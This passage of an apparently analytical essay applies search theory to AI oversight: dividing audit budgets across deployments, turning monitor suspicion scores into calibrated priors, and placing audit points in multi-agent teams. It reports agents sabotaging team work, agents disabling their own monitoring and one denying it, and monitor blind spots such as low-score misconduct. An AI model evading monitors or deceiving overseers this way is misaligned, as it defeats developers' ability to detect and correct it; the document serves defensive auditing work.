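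Dividing time in proportion to the priors lowers the chance of success by only 1.5 percentage points here. Small departures from the best plan usually make little difference, because near the optimum the last few minutes add about as much wherever reviewers spend them. In the previous section's example with twenty bad trajectories, an even split gives a 60 per cent chance of success. Koopman's rule puts about 61 of the 100 audits in the more likely cell, which raises that chance to only 61 per cent.

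Proportional division does much worse when there are many unlikely cells. Suppose one deployment has a prior of 0.5, a thousand others share the other half equally, and reviewers again have two hours and a detection rate of 1 everywhere. Proportional division gives one hour to the likely deployment and spreads the other hour across the rest, for a 32 per cent chance of success. Koopman's rule puts both hours in the likely deployment, for a 43 per cent chance. Under that rule, reviewers would start on the others only after spending 6.9 hours on the likely one. A developer with a long list of slightly suspicious deployments may therefore waste much of its budget by dividing it proportionally.

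When detection rates differ, the best split depends on the size of the budget. In an example from Hong, two cells are equally likely to hold the target, but searchers detect it at a rate of 1 per hour in the first and 2 per hour in the second. The second cell should get all of the first 21 minutes, because effort there is at first twice as likely to find the target. After that, two-thirds of any remaining time should go to the slower first cell. With two hours in total, the slow cell gets 1.10 hours and the fast one 0.90. Reviewers should therefore start where misconduct is easy to find, but with a large enough budget they should spend most of their time where it is hard to find.

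### Plans that survive a change of budget

In the three-deployment example, the best plan for two hours begins with the best plan for one hour. A search plan is uniformly optimal if, at every moment, no other plan could have given a higher chance of success with the effort spent so far.

Stone established conditions under which such a plan exists. As Hong restates them, costs must be proportional to effort, and each detection function must start at zero. If the search area consists of separate cells, each function must also be continuous, increasing and concave, so that each extra unit of effort adds no more than the one before. If the searcher can spread effort over a continuous area, the gain from extra effort may rise, provided each function is increasing and right-continuous (it may jump upwards, but must take its new value at the jump). For regular detection functions, whose slopes fall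 steadily, Stone's theorem also gives the plan, using the same calculation with L.

*On several properties of uniformly optimal search plans* (Hong, 2022) describes that calculation as gradually lowering a bar. The "attractiveness" of a cell is the return on a little more effort there. The searcher starts with the bar so high that no cell reaches it, then lowers it, adding effort to each cell that reaches the bar until its attractiveness falls back to the bar. The search stops when the budget runs out.

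Such a plan helps an audit team that does not know how many hours it will have. If a manager cuts the budget halfway through the month, the team has already used its time as well as possible. The plan also makes the search more likely to end early, which saves money. Richardson points out that it minimises the expected time to detection.

The team loses nothing if its budget grows later. Koopman noticed that if a search fails and the searcher divides extra time according to the updated probabilities, each place receives the same total time as it would have if all the time had been available from the start. Engler concludes that revising the plan during the search gains nothing in Koopman's model. The original plan already takes failure into account, because each later hour matters only if the earlier ones have found nothing.

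Auditors cannot rely on this as fully, because an unsuccessful audit may still teach them something. For example, a reviewer who finds no misconduct in forty transcripts may discover that the agents in that deployment had no network access, and so could not have done what the developer feared. The team should then update the prior and recalculate the plan.

Stone's conditions for separate cells exclude the S-shaped and threshold functions from the previous section, but they allow many functions besides the exponential. De Guenin had already extended Koopman's solution beyond the exponential in *Optimum Distribution of Effort* (1961), noting that the exponential suits many military searches but has drawbacks in other uses. Engler gives oil exploration as an example.

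### Whole looks with different costs

Auditors often cannot divide their effort into minutes, because half a reading may be worth nothing. Kadane (1967), in *The Role of the Neyman-Pearson Lemma In the Theory of Discrete Search*, solved the problem for whole looks, each with its own cost. Let p be the probability that the target is in a given cell, α the overlook probability there and c the cost of a look. For the jth look in that cell to succeed, the target must be there, the first j − 1 looks must have missed it, and the next must find it. Dividing the probability of all this by the cost gives Kadane's index,

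pαʲ⁻¹(1 − α)/c.

The searcher should take looks in decreasing order of this index until the budget runs out.

Suppose one of three long trajectories contains misconduct. Trajectory A has a prior of 0.5, takes two hours to read, and a reader who opens it overlooks misconduct 40 per cent of the time. B has a prior of 0.3, takes one hour and has an overlook probability of 0.2. C has a prior of 0.2, takes half an hour and has an overlook probability of 0.5. Assume also that repeated readings are independent, despite the doubts about this in the previous section. The first five looks in order are:

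| Look | Chance that it succeeds | Hours | Index, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reading of B | 0.24 | 1 | 0.24 |
| First reading of C | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| First reading of A | 0.30 | 2 | 0.15 |
| Second reading of C | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Second reading of A | 0.12 | 2 | 0.06 |

The most likely trajectory comes third. With four hours, reviewers should make the first four readings, which together succeed with probability 0.69. Two readings of A would also take four hours but succeed with probability only 0.42.

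Kadane's proof uses the Neyman-Pearson lemma from statistics. A statistician testing a hypothesis must choose which outcomes will lead to its rejection. Including an outcome raises both the risk of rejecting a true hypothesis and the chance of rejecting a false one. The lemma shows that, for a fixed total risk, the statistician should include the outcomes that add the most to that chance relative to the risk they add. Kadane replaced the outcomes with possible looks, the risk with each look's cost, and the chance of rightly rejecting the hypothesis with each look's chance of success. Unlike probabilities, the costs of endless looks don't add up to one, so he first extended the lemma to quantities with any total.

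Let r be the index at which the budget runs out. The plan contains every look with an index above r and none with an index below it. A rival plan must leave out some of these looks and add others. It loses at least r in probability for every hour it saves by leaving looks out, and gains at most r for every hour it spends on added looks. A rival plan that stays within the budget therefore cannot achieve a higher total probability.

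The order also never puts a cell's second reading before its first, because each miss multiplies the cell's index by α and so lowers it. Kadane showed that the costs and overlook probabilities can change from one look to the next, provided that the ratio of success to cost never rises within a cell. *Optimal discrete search with technological choice* (Kadane, 2015) later added a choice of search methods in each location, each with its own cost and overlook probability. An auditor faces a similar choice between a person and a trusted model.

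### Hours left over

The rule is exact only if the chosen looks use up the budget. Suppose the reviewers in the example have three hours. After reading B and C, they have an hour and a half left, which is not enough for A. If they continue down the list and take whatever fits, they read C three more times and succeed with probability 0.43. Reading only A and B instead would take exactly three hours and succeed with probability 0.54.

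Kadane recognised this as a version of the knapsack problem, which is to fill a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable set of items. He also gave simple bounds on the best plan's probability of success. B and C, the looks chosen before the first one that doesn't fit, succeed with probability 0.34, so the best plan must do at least that well. If reviewers could read three-quarters of A for three-quarters of the benefit, they would reach 0.565, and no plan with whole looks can do better.

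These bounds differ by less than the value of the single look that did not fit. That gap can be large with three trajectories, but it is usually negligible for a developer running 400 small audits, so the ordered list is good enough.

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), which proposes a system for managing long-lived AI agents, includes an audit scheduler that works this way. The scheduler chooses among several kinds of check under a fixed budget for each cycle, where check k has cost cₖ and estimated strength sₖ. It aims to maximise the chance that at least one chosen check succeeds, which is 1 minus the product of (1 − sₖ) over the chosen checks. It ranks checks by how much each lowers the logarithm of that product per unit of cost.

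The ranking uses a logarithm because these checks all look for the same fault and can duplicate one another, unlike looks in separate cells. Suppose one check has a strength of 0.9 and costs three units, while three others each have a strength of 0.5 and cost one unit. Dividing strength by cost ranks the cheap checks first, at 0.5 to 0.3. But for the same three units, the three cheap checks together succeed with probability 0.875, which is less than 0.9, and the logarithmic ranking correctly puts the expensive check first. This calculation assumes that the checks fail independently, which is doubtful given the evidence on correlated reviewers.

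### The same order finds the target sooner

A developer looking for the cause of a known incident may care more about the expected cost of finding it than about a fixed budget. The same order of looks also minimises that cost. David Blackwell and William Black proved this independently in the 1960s. *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games* (Lidbetter, 2025) gives Black's proof, which compares areas on a graph.

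Comparing the two possible orders of neighbouring looks A and B shows why the rule works. Reading B first saves A's two hours whenever B succeeds, an average saving of 0.24 × 2, or 0.48 hours. Reading A first saves B's one hour whenever A succeeds, an average of 0.30 hours, so B should go first. In general, the look with the higher success probability per hour should go first. Swapping any two neighbouring looks that break this order lowers the plan's expected time.

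Lidbetter also shows that, at any point in a search, the next look should be the one with the highest search index, which is its current probability of success divided by its cost. Failed looks don't change the order of the looks that remain, because Bayes' rule divides the remaining probabilities by the same number in every cell. When looks never miss, the rule reduces to ranking cells by p/c, which is equivalent to Smith's rule, a 1956 rule for scheduling jobs.

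Some looks are useful only after others. A reviewer may need to spend an hour learning how a deployment works before a second hour there is likely to find anything. Kadane and Simon's *Optimal Detection Search* shows how to minimise expected cost when some looks must come before others. The searcher compares whole blocks of looks by their total chance of success divided by their total cost.

Suppose the first hour in an unfamiliar deployment finds the misconduct with probability 0.02, and a second hour, possible only after the first, finds it with probability 0.30. An hour elsewhere would find it with probability 0.10. If the reviewer compares only the next hour, the unfamiliar deployment ranks last. But its two hours average 0.16 per hour, so the reviewer should start there and spend both hours.

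### Why ranking by score can be wrong

Many reviewers start with the output that has the highest suspicion score and work down. Even if the scores are accurate probabilities, this order is best only when reviewing each output uses the same amount of the budget and reviewers are equally good at recognising misconduct in each.

Suppose a calibrated monitor gives a long coding session a 2 per cent chance of containing misconduct and a shorter trajectory a 1 per cent chance. The long session takes three hours to check and the shorter one takes half an hour. If reviewers are equally likely to recognise misconduct in both, the long session offers 0.67 percentage points of probability per hour of review and the shorter one offers 2. A queue sorted by score would put the long session first, even though reviewers could check six trajectories like the shorter one in the same time, with about three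 times the chance of finding misconduct.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, tested a related idea on wrong answers from AI assistants. They multiplied each answer's estimated risk of being wrong by its impact and by how readily a reviewer could correct it, divided the result by the cost of review, and ranked the answers by this score. Their benchmark had 720 answers to questions about financial documents and scientific claims, half of them deliberately wrong. Reviewers could check 144 answers (20 per cent).

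Ranking by risk alone already selected almost nothing but wrong answers, so the second ranking could not find many more, but it did select different ones. About 102 of its selections were errors that a reviewer could correct from the evidence, compared with about 43 when ranking by risk alone. After review, 72 per cent of wrong answers remained uncorrected under the second ranking, compared with 88 per cent under ranking by risk alone.

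This shows that a queue can change greatly while the risk estimates stay the same, but it does not test the effect of review costs, because Park and colleagues set them all to one in the main experiment. They also assigned the correctability and impact values themselves, by type of error. The new ranking left more severe errors unreviewed, including every case in which an answer had overstated the scope of its evidence. An auditor looking for serious misconduct would not want to skip a case because it is hard to correct. For that purpose, the value of a look should depend on the harm that detection would prevent.

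### When one audit changes the value of another

The premise that cells are separate does not hold for teams of AI agents, because the agents use one another's work. An auditor who checks a late result may also examine the earlier messages that led to it, and a separate audit of those messages is then less valuable.

*BRA-Audit* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this case. The method represents the team's work as a graph in which each node is a piece of output, such as a message or tool result, and arrows lead from each piece to those that depend on it. Before each round, it chooses a limited number of audit points. At each one, an auditor model reads the output and everything that led to it, back to the previous audit point on each path. If the auditor finds no problem, later agents can trust the output. Otherwise, the system blocks the affected work, rolls it back and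 runs it again.

The method gives every output a weight equal to the number of rounds since an auditor last checked the agent that produced it, multiplied by the number of outputs that depend on it, including the output itself. An output's exposure is its own weight plus the weights of all earlier outputs that can reach it without passing through an audit point. The goal is to minimise the total exposure of all outputs. The method picks the audit point that reduces this total most, recalculates the value of every remaining point, and repeats until the budget runs out.

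The recalculation matters, for example, in a chain of six agents where each passes its output to the next. If all six are equally overdue for an audit, with a gap of one round, their weights are 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the total exposure is 91. Auditing only the third agent's output removes 45 and auditing only the second's removes 44, so these two would top a fixed ranking. But once the third is an audit point, auditing the second removes only 11 more, while auditing the first removes 12. Following the fixed ranking therefore removes 56 in total, while choosing step by step, as the method does, removes 57.

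The best pair to audit is the second and fourth agents, although neither is the best single choice. Auditing both removes 58. When audits overlap like this, no index calculated separately for each point can guarantee the best plan, and the step-by-step method is only an approximation, though it loses very little in this small example.

Wang and colleagues tested BRA-Audit on coordination problems on networks, 150 logical reasoning questions, and an open-ended exercise in which agents develop research ideas together. They instructed 20 per cent of the agents to sabotage the work with false claims and corrupted results. On the coordination problems, sabotage lowered the average score from 0.816 to 0.441, and BRA-Audit raised it back to 0.821. PeerGuard, a method in which agents inspect one another's work in every round, reached 0.836, but BRA-Audit used 17 per cent fewer tokens, the units of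 text that models process and a common measure of their cost.

The most relevant comparison for dividing a budget is between BRA-Audit and the same number of audit points placed at random. Wang and colleagues made it on the other two kinds of task, auditing 40 per cent of the possible points:

| Audit points | Reasoning score | Reasoning tokens | Research score | Research tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
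| 20%, BRA-Audit | 0.760 | 6,900 | 0.757 | 33,200 |
| 40%, random | 0.820 | 8,010 | 0.821 | 37,400 |
| 40%, BRA-Audit | 0.860 | 8,180 | 0.902 | 38,500 |
| 60%, BRA-Audit | 0.873 | 9,570 | 0.906 | 42,900 |
| 100% | 0.893 | 11,310 | 0.897 | 46,800 |

Using BRA-Audit instead of random placement added four percentage points on reasoning and eight on research. Even random audits produced most of the recovery. Without audits, sabotage had reduced the scores to 0.393 on reasoning and 0.377 on research, and random placement achieved about nine-tenths of BRA-Audit's improvement on reasoning and five-sixths on research. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of recalculating after each choice, because a fixed ranking by the same weights would probably have beaten random placement too.

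Total token use did not rise in proportion to the number of points audited either. On the reasoning questions, raising the share of audited points from 20 to 100 per cent increased the tokens spent on auditing from 740 to 5,570, but reduced those spent on redoing work from 2,840 to 940, because auditors caught errors before they spread. On runs without sabotage, the auditors raised no false alarms at 20 per cent coverage, but at full coverage they wrongly flagged 12 per cent of the reasoning runs and 16 per cent of the research runs.

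The saboteurs in these experiments tried to make the task fail, and Wang and colleagues measured how well the team performed afterwards. An agent that completes its task while secretly doing something else might not lower the team's score. The experiments therefore support placing audits according to how agents depend on one another, but they don't show how often such audits would find hidden misconduct.

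A developer could combine the two approaches. Deployments that share no files or messages are close to the separate cells of the classical theory, so Koopman's or Kadane's rule can divide the budget between them. Within a team of connected agents, the developer would have to recalculate the value of the remaining audits after choosing each one. BRA-Audit's weights measure how far an error could spread and how long an agent has gone unchecked, but not how likely the agent is to have misbehaved. To find misconduct rather than limit its effects, the developer would also need that probability.

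## Priors: turning suspicion scores into probabilities

Koopman's rule needs a prior for each cell. The three-deployment example used assumed priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The planners of the *Scorpion* search built their priors from experts' scenarios. An AI developer can combine expert judgement with base rates, past incidents, test results and monitor scores, but still has to turn this evidence into priors.

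### Where a prior could come from

A base rate is the share of all trajectories that are bad. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding trajectories over five months, and about 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity. If the total was 20 million, that is one alert per 20,000 trajectories. The rate of real misconduct could be lower, because many alerts came from the company's own red-teaming (staged attacks that test its defences), or higher, because monitors miss some cases.

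Past incidents can inform the priors. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covers the first cases that OpenAI published under a new disclosure framework. But incident counts also depend on where a developer has looked. Suppose it has confirmed four incidents in deployment A, where its checks catch 80 per cent of misconduct, and one in deployment B, where they catch 10 per cent. Dividing by the catch rates suggests about five incidents in A and ten in B. B should probably get the higher prior, although its estimate rests on a single case.

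Tests can show what a model is capable of doing, but they are too small to reveal rare behaviour. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that people now use language models so heavily that events almost impossible to observe in testing will occur after release. If a model misbehaves once in a million trajectories, 10,000 tests have a 1 per cent chance of showing it. If users then run two million trajectories a month, the chance of at least one case each month is 86 per cent.

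This evidence mostly describes whole deployments or kinds of task, so developers rely on the monitor's score to distinguish between trajectories within a deployment.

### From a score to a probability

If a suspicion score is a calibrated probability, 90 per cent of the trajectories that score 0.9 are bad. A likelihood ratio measures how many times more common a score is among bad trajectories than among harmless ones. It describes how well the monitor distinguishes the two, and it doesn't depend on how rare misconduct is.

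Bayes' rule combines the likelihood ratio with the base rate:

odds after seeing the score = odds before × likelihood ratio.

Suppose one trajectory in 100,000 is bad, and scores in a certain band are 500 times as common among bad trajectories as among harmless ones. The odds that a trajectory in that band is bad are then 500 to 99,999, up from 1 to 99,999, a probability of about 0.5 per cent. In terms of counts, ten million trajectories would include 100 bad ones. If the band contains half of those and 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones, it holds 50 bad trajectories and about 10,000 harmless ones, so again about 0.5 per cent are bad.

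The score has made misconduct 500 times as likely, yet 199 of every 200 trajectories in the band are harmless. The base rate matters just as much as the monitor:

| Likelihood ratio | 8% of trajectories bad | 1 in 1,000 bad | 1 in 100,000 bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 60% | 1.7% | 0.017% |
| 500 | 98% | 33% | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 91% | 9% |

The top row corresponds to a real monitor. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark of rogue agents, reports that a language-model judge flagged 95.4 per cent of rogue trajectories and 5.6 per cent of harmless ones, a likelihood ratio of about 17. In the test set, where 8.1 per cent of trajectories were rogue, 60 per cent of the judge's alerts were correct. A simpler detector caught 86 per cent of rogue trajectories but also flagged 78 per cent of harmless ones. Its likelihood ratio was 1.1, so an alert barely changed the probability that a trajectory was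 rogue.

*StepShield* calls its 8.1 per cent a realistic base rate. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether monitors can predict misbehaviour, uses 8 per cent. It explains that this is the rate of malicious requests from users, the closest available proxy for misbehaviour by models. If agents commit serious misconduct in one of every 100,000 trajectories, these figures are about 8,000 times too high. At that rate, about one in 5,900 of the *StepShield* judge's alerts would be correct.

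A developer can multiply two monitors' likelihood ratios only if the monitors' errors are independent. If each monitor has a ratio of 17 and both raise an alert, multiplying gives a combined ratio of 289, but the evidence on correlated errors suggests that the true figure would often be much lower.

### When to audit the highest scores first

In *Back to Basics* (2026), a study of monitoring, the monitor's instructions state that auditors will check only the 1 per cent of trajectories with the highest scores. This policy finds the most misconduct if all audits are equal in cost and reliability and a higher score always means a higher probability of misconduct. The second condition holds when all the trajectories have the same base rate and the likelihood ratio rises with the score.

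Suspicion scores do not have to be calibrated to pick out the most suspicious trajectories, since any conversion that keeps their order selects the same ones. A developer needs calibration to compare scores from different monitors or deployments, or to divide a probability by the cost of an audit.

The likelihood ratio does not always rise with the score. Suppose the band from 0.9 to 1 contains 20 per cent of bad trajectories and 0.2 per cent of harmless ones, perhaps because legitimate security work is full of attack commands, while the band from 0.7 to 0.9 contains 30 per cent of bad trajectories and 0.05 per cent of harmless ones. The likelihood ratios are 100 and 600, so when misconduct is rare, an audit in the lower band is about six times as likely to find it. Removing known red-team exercises and security work from the queue could make the ratio rise with the score.

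Ranking trajectories from different deployments by score alone causes a similar problem. In a deployment where one trajectory in a million is bad, a trajectory whose score has a likelihood ratio of 500 has a 0.05 per cent probability of being bad. Where one in 10,000 is bad, a lower score with a ratio of 50 gives a probability of 0.5 per cent. The developer should combine each score with its own deployment's base rate before merging the queues.

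A single score also mixes different kinds of misconduct, and monitors recognise some kinds better than others. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) found that monitors missed much of the sycophancy and bias in its tests but raised few false alarms about it. Results for specification gaming, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its task is defined, fell in the middle and varied widely between models. Auditing only the highest scores would therefore favour the kinds of misconduct that the monitor detects most easily. This policy also assumes that the audited model cannot lower its own score.

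### How well calibrated are monitors?

Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly find that language models are overconfident judges. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports that judges' predicted confidence significantly exceeds their accuracy, and *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) describes the same problem. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) criticizes researchers who use models as judges for relying on calibrated confidence without checking it, although most benchmarks already contain the data needed to do so.

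The most detailed figures come from content moderation. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) asked six general-purpose models whether to flag each of about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks. The main measure was expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. It ranged from 0.126 to 0.368, and all six models were overconfident.

Hu then applied temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of each answer by one number fitted to labelled examples. The best number ranged from 2.7 to 9.0 across models. Dividing by 9 turns a confidence of 99.99 per cent into 74 per cent. The correction reduced calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6 and left the ranking unchanged.

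Calibration error differed between harmful and harmless items. Llama-3.1-8B, the worst-calibrated model, had an error of only 0.03 on harmful items but 0.73 on harmless ones, because it wrongly flagged 85 per cent of the harmless items. Real traffic consists almost entirely of harmless trajectories, so the error on harmless items would matter more to an auditor than the overall error of 0.368.

A monitor can be well calibrated and still miss too much to be useful. OLMo-2-7B, the best calibrated of the five models that Hu ranked, missed 54 per cent of harmful items. Conversely, *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that two of the strongest guard models, which specialise in detecting unsafe content, had less reliable confidence estimates than a new rival.

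Most of the models in *Safety-Flag* are small open ones, and today's best monitors may do better. But half the items in its test set are harmful, which is a limitation for monitors of any quality. On such a set, a perfectly calibrated score of 0.99 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 99. If one trajectory in 100,000 is bad, that score corresponds to a probability of harm of about 0.1 per cent. A monitor calibrated on balanced examples would therefore overstate the danger about a thousandfold unless the developer corrected for the base rate.

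Calibrating on real traffic is hard when misconduct is rare. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that about 100 labelled examples were enough to calibrate the combined verdicts of noisy judges, but if one trajectory in 100,000 is bad, a random sample of 100 has only a 0.1 per cent chance of including a bad one. Developers can use ordinary traffic to measure how harmless trajectories score, but for bad ones they have to rely mainly on staged or planted misconduct. If that misconduct is easier to detect than the real kind, the estimated likelihood ratio will be too high.

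Auditors can still check the band where they spend most of their time. If 0.5 per cent of its trajectories are bad, 1,000 random audits within the band will find about five. Finding exactly five would give a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.16 to 1.2 per cent. That interval is wide, but it is enough to show that a score of 0.99 does not mean a 99 per cent chance that a trajectory is bad.

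### Estimating a rate from few cases or none

If auditors read n random trajectories and find no misconduct, they can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the rate of misconduct is below about 3/n. After 400 clean audits the limit is 0.75 per cent, which would still allow 15,000 bad trajectories among two million. Lowering the limit to one in 100,000 would take 300,000 clean audits, and more if auditors sometimes miss misconduct.

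After 400 audits without a find, the best estimate of the rate depends on the prior. A uniform prior, which treats every possible rate as equally likely, gives an estimate of 0.25 per cent. Jeffreys' prior, a standard alternative, gives 0.12 per cent. We cannot tell from the audits which estimate is better, and a rate of 0.001 per cent would also be consistent with them.

A zero from an automated monitor is even weaker evidence. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. In one batch of 100 test conversations, the automated check that could fail a conversation failed none, while people who read the transcripts confirmed 23 distinct defects. The usual calculation gives an upper limit of 3.7 per cent, but that limit applies only to how often the check fails a conversation, not to how often conversations contain defects.

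A design error partly caused the zero. The model that judged a set of 220 conversations noted suspected bugs in 125 of them, but the check ignored those notes and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. A developer who used the zero as a base rate for bugs would have been measuring only those three kinds of failure.

When a monitor does flag something, statisticians have a standard correction for its errors, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends. Let m be the share of all trajectories that the monitor flags, r the share of bad ones it flags and f its false-flag rate. The true rate is then

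(m − f) ÷ (r − f).

When misconduct is rare, the result depends heavily on f. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses a language model to measure what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. By the paper's calculation, if 0.1 per cent of views are violations, a false-flag rate of 0.1 per cent makes about half of the detections false.

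With one bad trajectory in 100,000, the same false-flag rate would make about 99 per cent of flags false. Suppose the monitor catches 90 per cent of bad trajectories and its false-flag rate is exactly 0.1 per cent. If the developer estimates that rate as 0.098 per cent, the corrected rate of misconduct is more than three times the true rate. If the estimate is 0.102 per cent, the corrected rate is negative. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when a judge separates good outputs from bad ones poorly, because it divides by a number close to zero. Zhang and colleagues point out that no correction can recover the true rate when the monitor flags nothing.

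Researchers are developing methods to estimate the probability of rare failures without waiting for them to occur. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) notes that such methods sometimes estimate a probability of exactly zero, and proposes a way to score the methods that keeps the score finite when this happens.

A prior of zero is a problem in a search too, because it stays at zero when Bayes' rule multiplies it by the likelihood ratio, whatever the monitor finds. Koopman's rule therefore never assigns the cell any time. In the five months that IT Brief UK describes, no real conversation triggered OpenAI's highest severity level. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) later reported that agents had weakened internal safety monitoring during their tasks, and that one then denied it. Whatever severity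 level those cases deserved, a developer that had given such behaviour a prior of zero would have had no reason to look for it.

### What a plan promises and what it delivers

Even a carefully built prior describes only what the searcher believes. Hong (2025), in *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan*, therefore distinguishes two probabilities of success. The subjective detection probability is the sum that Koopman's rule maximises, p₁b₁(z₁) + … + pₙbₙ(zₙ). The true detection probability is bₖ(zₖ), where k is the cell that contains the target. It depends on the effort spent in that cell and not directly on the prior.

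Take two cells with priors p and 1 − p, where p is above one half, and a detection rate of 1 per hour. If the searcher has Z hours and this is enough to search both cells, the best plan has a subjective detection probability of

1 − 2√(p(1 − p)) e^(−Z/2).

The true detection probability is 1 − √((1 − p)/p) e^(−Z/2) if the target is in the more likely cell, and 1 − √(p/(1 − p)) e^(−Z/2) if it is in the other cell.

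With p = 2/3 and two hours, the plan promises 0.65 but delivers 0.74 or 0.48. Hong compares it with a plan that puts more time in the first cell, as someone who gave that cell a prior of 0.8 would do:

| Hours in each cell | Subjective probability | True probability, target in cell 1 | True probability, target in cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.35 and 0.65 (best for p = 2/3) | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
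| 1.69 and 0.31 (best for p = 0.8) | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| 1 and 1 (even split) | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

If the target is in the first cell, the plan that looks slightly worse beforehand is clearly better. Hong proves more generally that, under mild conditions, for any prior there is another whose best plan has a higher true detection probability at every moment. If some other cell has a higher prior than the target's cell, swapping the two values gives such a prior. If the target's cell already has the highest prior, raising it further has the same effect, unless the original plan already puts all its effort there.

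This left open whether some plan might maximise the true probability. In a 2026 paper, Hong argued that nobody can construct one, because it would have to put all its effort in the cell that contains the target, and the searcher does not know which cell that is. Ruling out plans that search only one cell does not help, because the planner would then need to know how often the target ends up in each cell when the same loss is repeated, and a particular submarine sinks only once.

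AI developers are in a slightly better position because their models perform similar tasks millions of times, so they can gradually learn how often recurring misconduct happens in each deployment. They still have to rely on judgement for kinds of misconduct that have never occurred before, much as the *Scorpion* planners did.

In the three-deployment example, the best plan for two hours has a 0.588 chance of success. Its chance is 0.74 if the misconduct is in the first deployment, 0.48 if it is in the second and 0 if it is in the third, which receives no time. The 0.588 is the average of these chances, weighted by the priors. A developer that reports 0.588 as the audit's chance of success should also report the priors.

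The true probability is also zero when the target lies outside every cell on the map. Hong gives the early search for Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 as an example. Anthropic's first search of its transcripts had the same problem.

### When experts disagree

Suppose a developer's security team is 99 per cent sure that the misconduct is in deployment A rather than B, while its research team gives A only 17 per cent. The developer gives the security team's view a weight of 0.75. It could average the two priors, which puts A at 0.785, and make the best plan for that probability. Or it could make the best plan for each team's prior and average the hours.

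These are the priors and weights from an example by Hong. With a detection rate of 1 per hour and five hours in total, the two methods compare as follows:

| Method | Hours in A and B | Success expected under the averaged prior | True probability, misconduct in A | True probability, misconduct in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool the priors | 3.15 and 1.85 | 0.93 | 0.957 | 0.843 |
| Pool the plans | 4.02 and 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.982 | 0.623 |

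Hong uses the case in which the target is in A to show that pooling the priors can do worse than pooling the plans. But the difference in that case is small, and pooling the plans does much worse if the target is in B. Judged by the averaged prior, pooling the priors always does at least as well as pooling the plans, because Koopman's rule maximises the probability of detection under that prior.

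The two methods differ because the hours in this example depend on the logarithm of the odds. A prior of 99 per cent has extreme odds, so it pulls the averaged plan strongly towards A, giving the same hours as a single prior of about 0.955. Pooling plans therefore gives extra influence to whoever is most certain, which is sensible only if that person has good reason to be. Without evidence of that, pooling the priors is safer. Planners also pooled priors in several successful searches at sea.

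### Why use a rough prior

Every way of dividing a budget implicitly assumes some prior. When detection rates are equal, an even split is best for someone who thinks every cell is equally likely to contain the target. A developer that refuses to estimate priors therefore still relies on one, and often a poor one. Hong advises search teams to use a prior that honestly reflects what they know, and warns against choosing a distribution for mathematical convenience. Treating raw monitor scores as probabilities would be a similar mistake.

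Auditors need only the relative sizes of the priors to divide a fixed budget, so the overall base rate, which is the hardest number to estimate, does not affect where they should look. If every prior is ten times too high, the estimated return on every hour is also ten times too high, and the best division stays the same. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark of tools that verify citations, makes a similar point about comparing detectors. If 2 per cent of citations were faulty, only 4 per cent of the flags raised by OpenAI's GPT-5.1 would be correct, but the benchmark ranks the tools in the same order at any base rate. The developer still needs the overall rate to decide whether an audit is worth its cost.

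Moderate errors in the relative rates do little harm. Suppose the true frequencies in the three-deployment example are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but the developer plans for 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The developer's chance of success in two hours falls from 0.588 to 0.569. If the developer swaps the first two rates and plans for 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the chance is 0.51, still better than the 0.487 from an even split.

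More time also makes up for a bad prior. Hong proves that the true detection probability of the best plan approaches one as the search continues, as long as no prior is zero and enough effort in any cell would eventually find the target. If the misconduct is in the third deployment, auditors who knew this would need 2.3 hours for a 90 per cent chance of finding it. Auditors who followed the plan for priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would need 9.8 hours in total, and would find nothing if their budget were fixed at two hours.

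A prior that gets the order backwards sharply lowers the chance of success. If the developer plans for frequencies of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 when the true ones are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, that chance is only 0.22, less than half what an even split would give. Auditors who read only the highest-scoring trajectories would never discover that the low scores were wrong. Developers can guard against this by spending some audits on trajectories with a low prior probability of being bad. Similarly, in Pinterest's system, Dobi and colleagues use risk scores to choose which items to sample, but they give every item some chance of selection and never treat a score as proof of a violation.

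## Cheap model review, costly human review and false alarms

AI developers can usually check a trajectory in more than one way. A trusted model may read it for a few cents, while a person may need ten minutes but notice much more. The developer has to decide which check to use on which trajectories and allow for false alarms, because every harmless trajectory the cheap check flags takes up a reviewer's time.

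### Choosing between a model and a person

In 2015 Kadane worked out how a searcher with a fixed budget should choose among several technologies. The rule is simplest when there is only one cell to search. Let q be the probability that a look detects a target that is there, and t the time the look takes. Clarkson (2020), in *Optimal Search in Discrete Locations*, restates the rule: always use the technology with the largest value of

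−ln(1 − q)/t,

provided the searcher can cut the last look short when time runs out.

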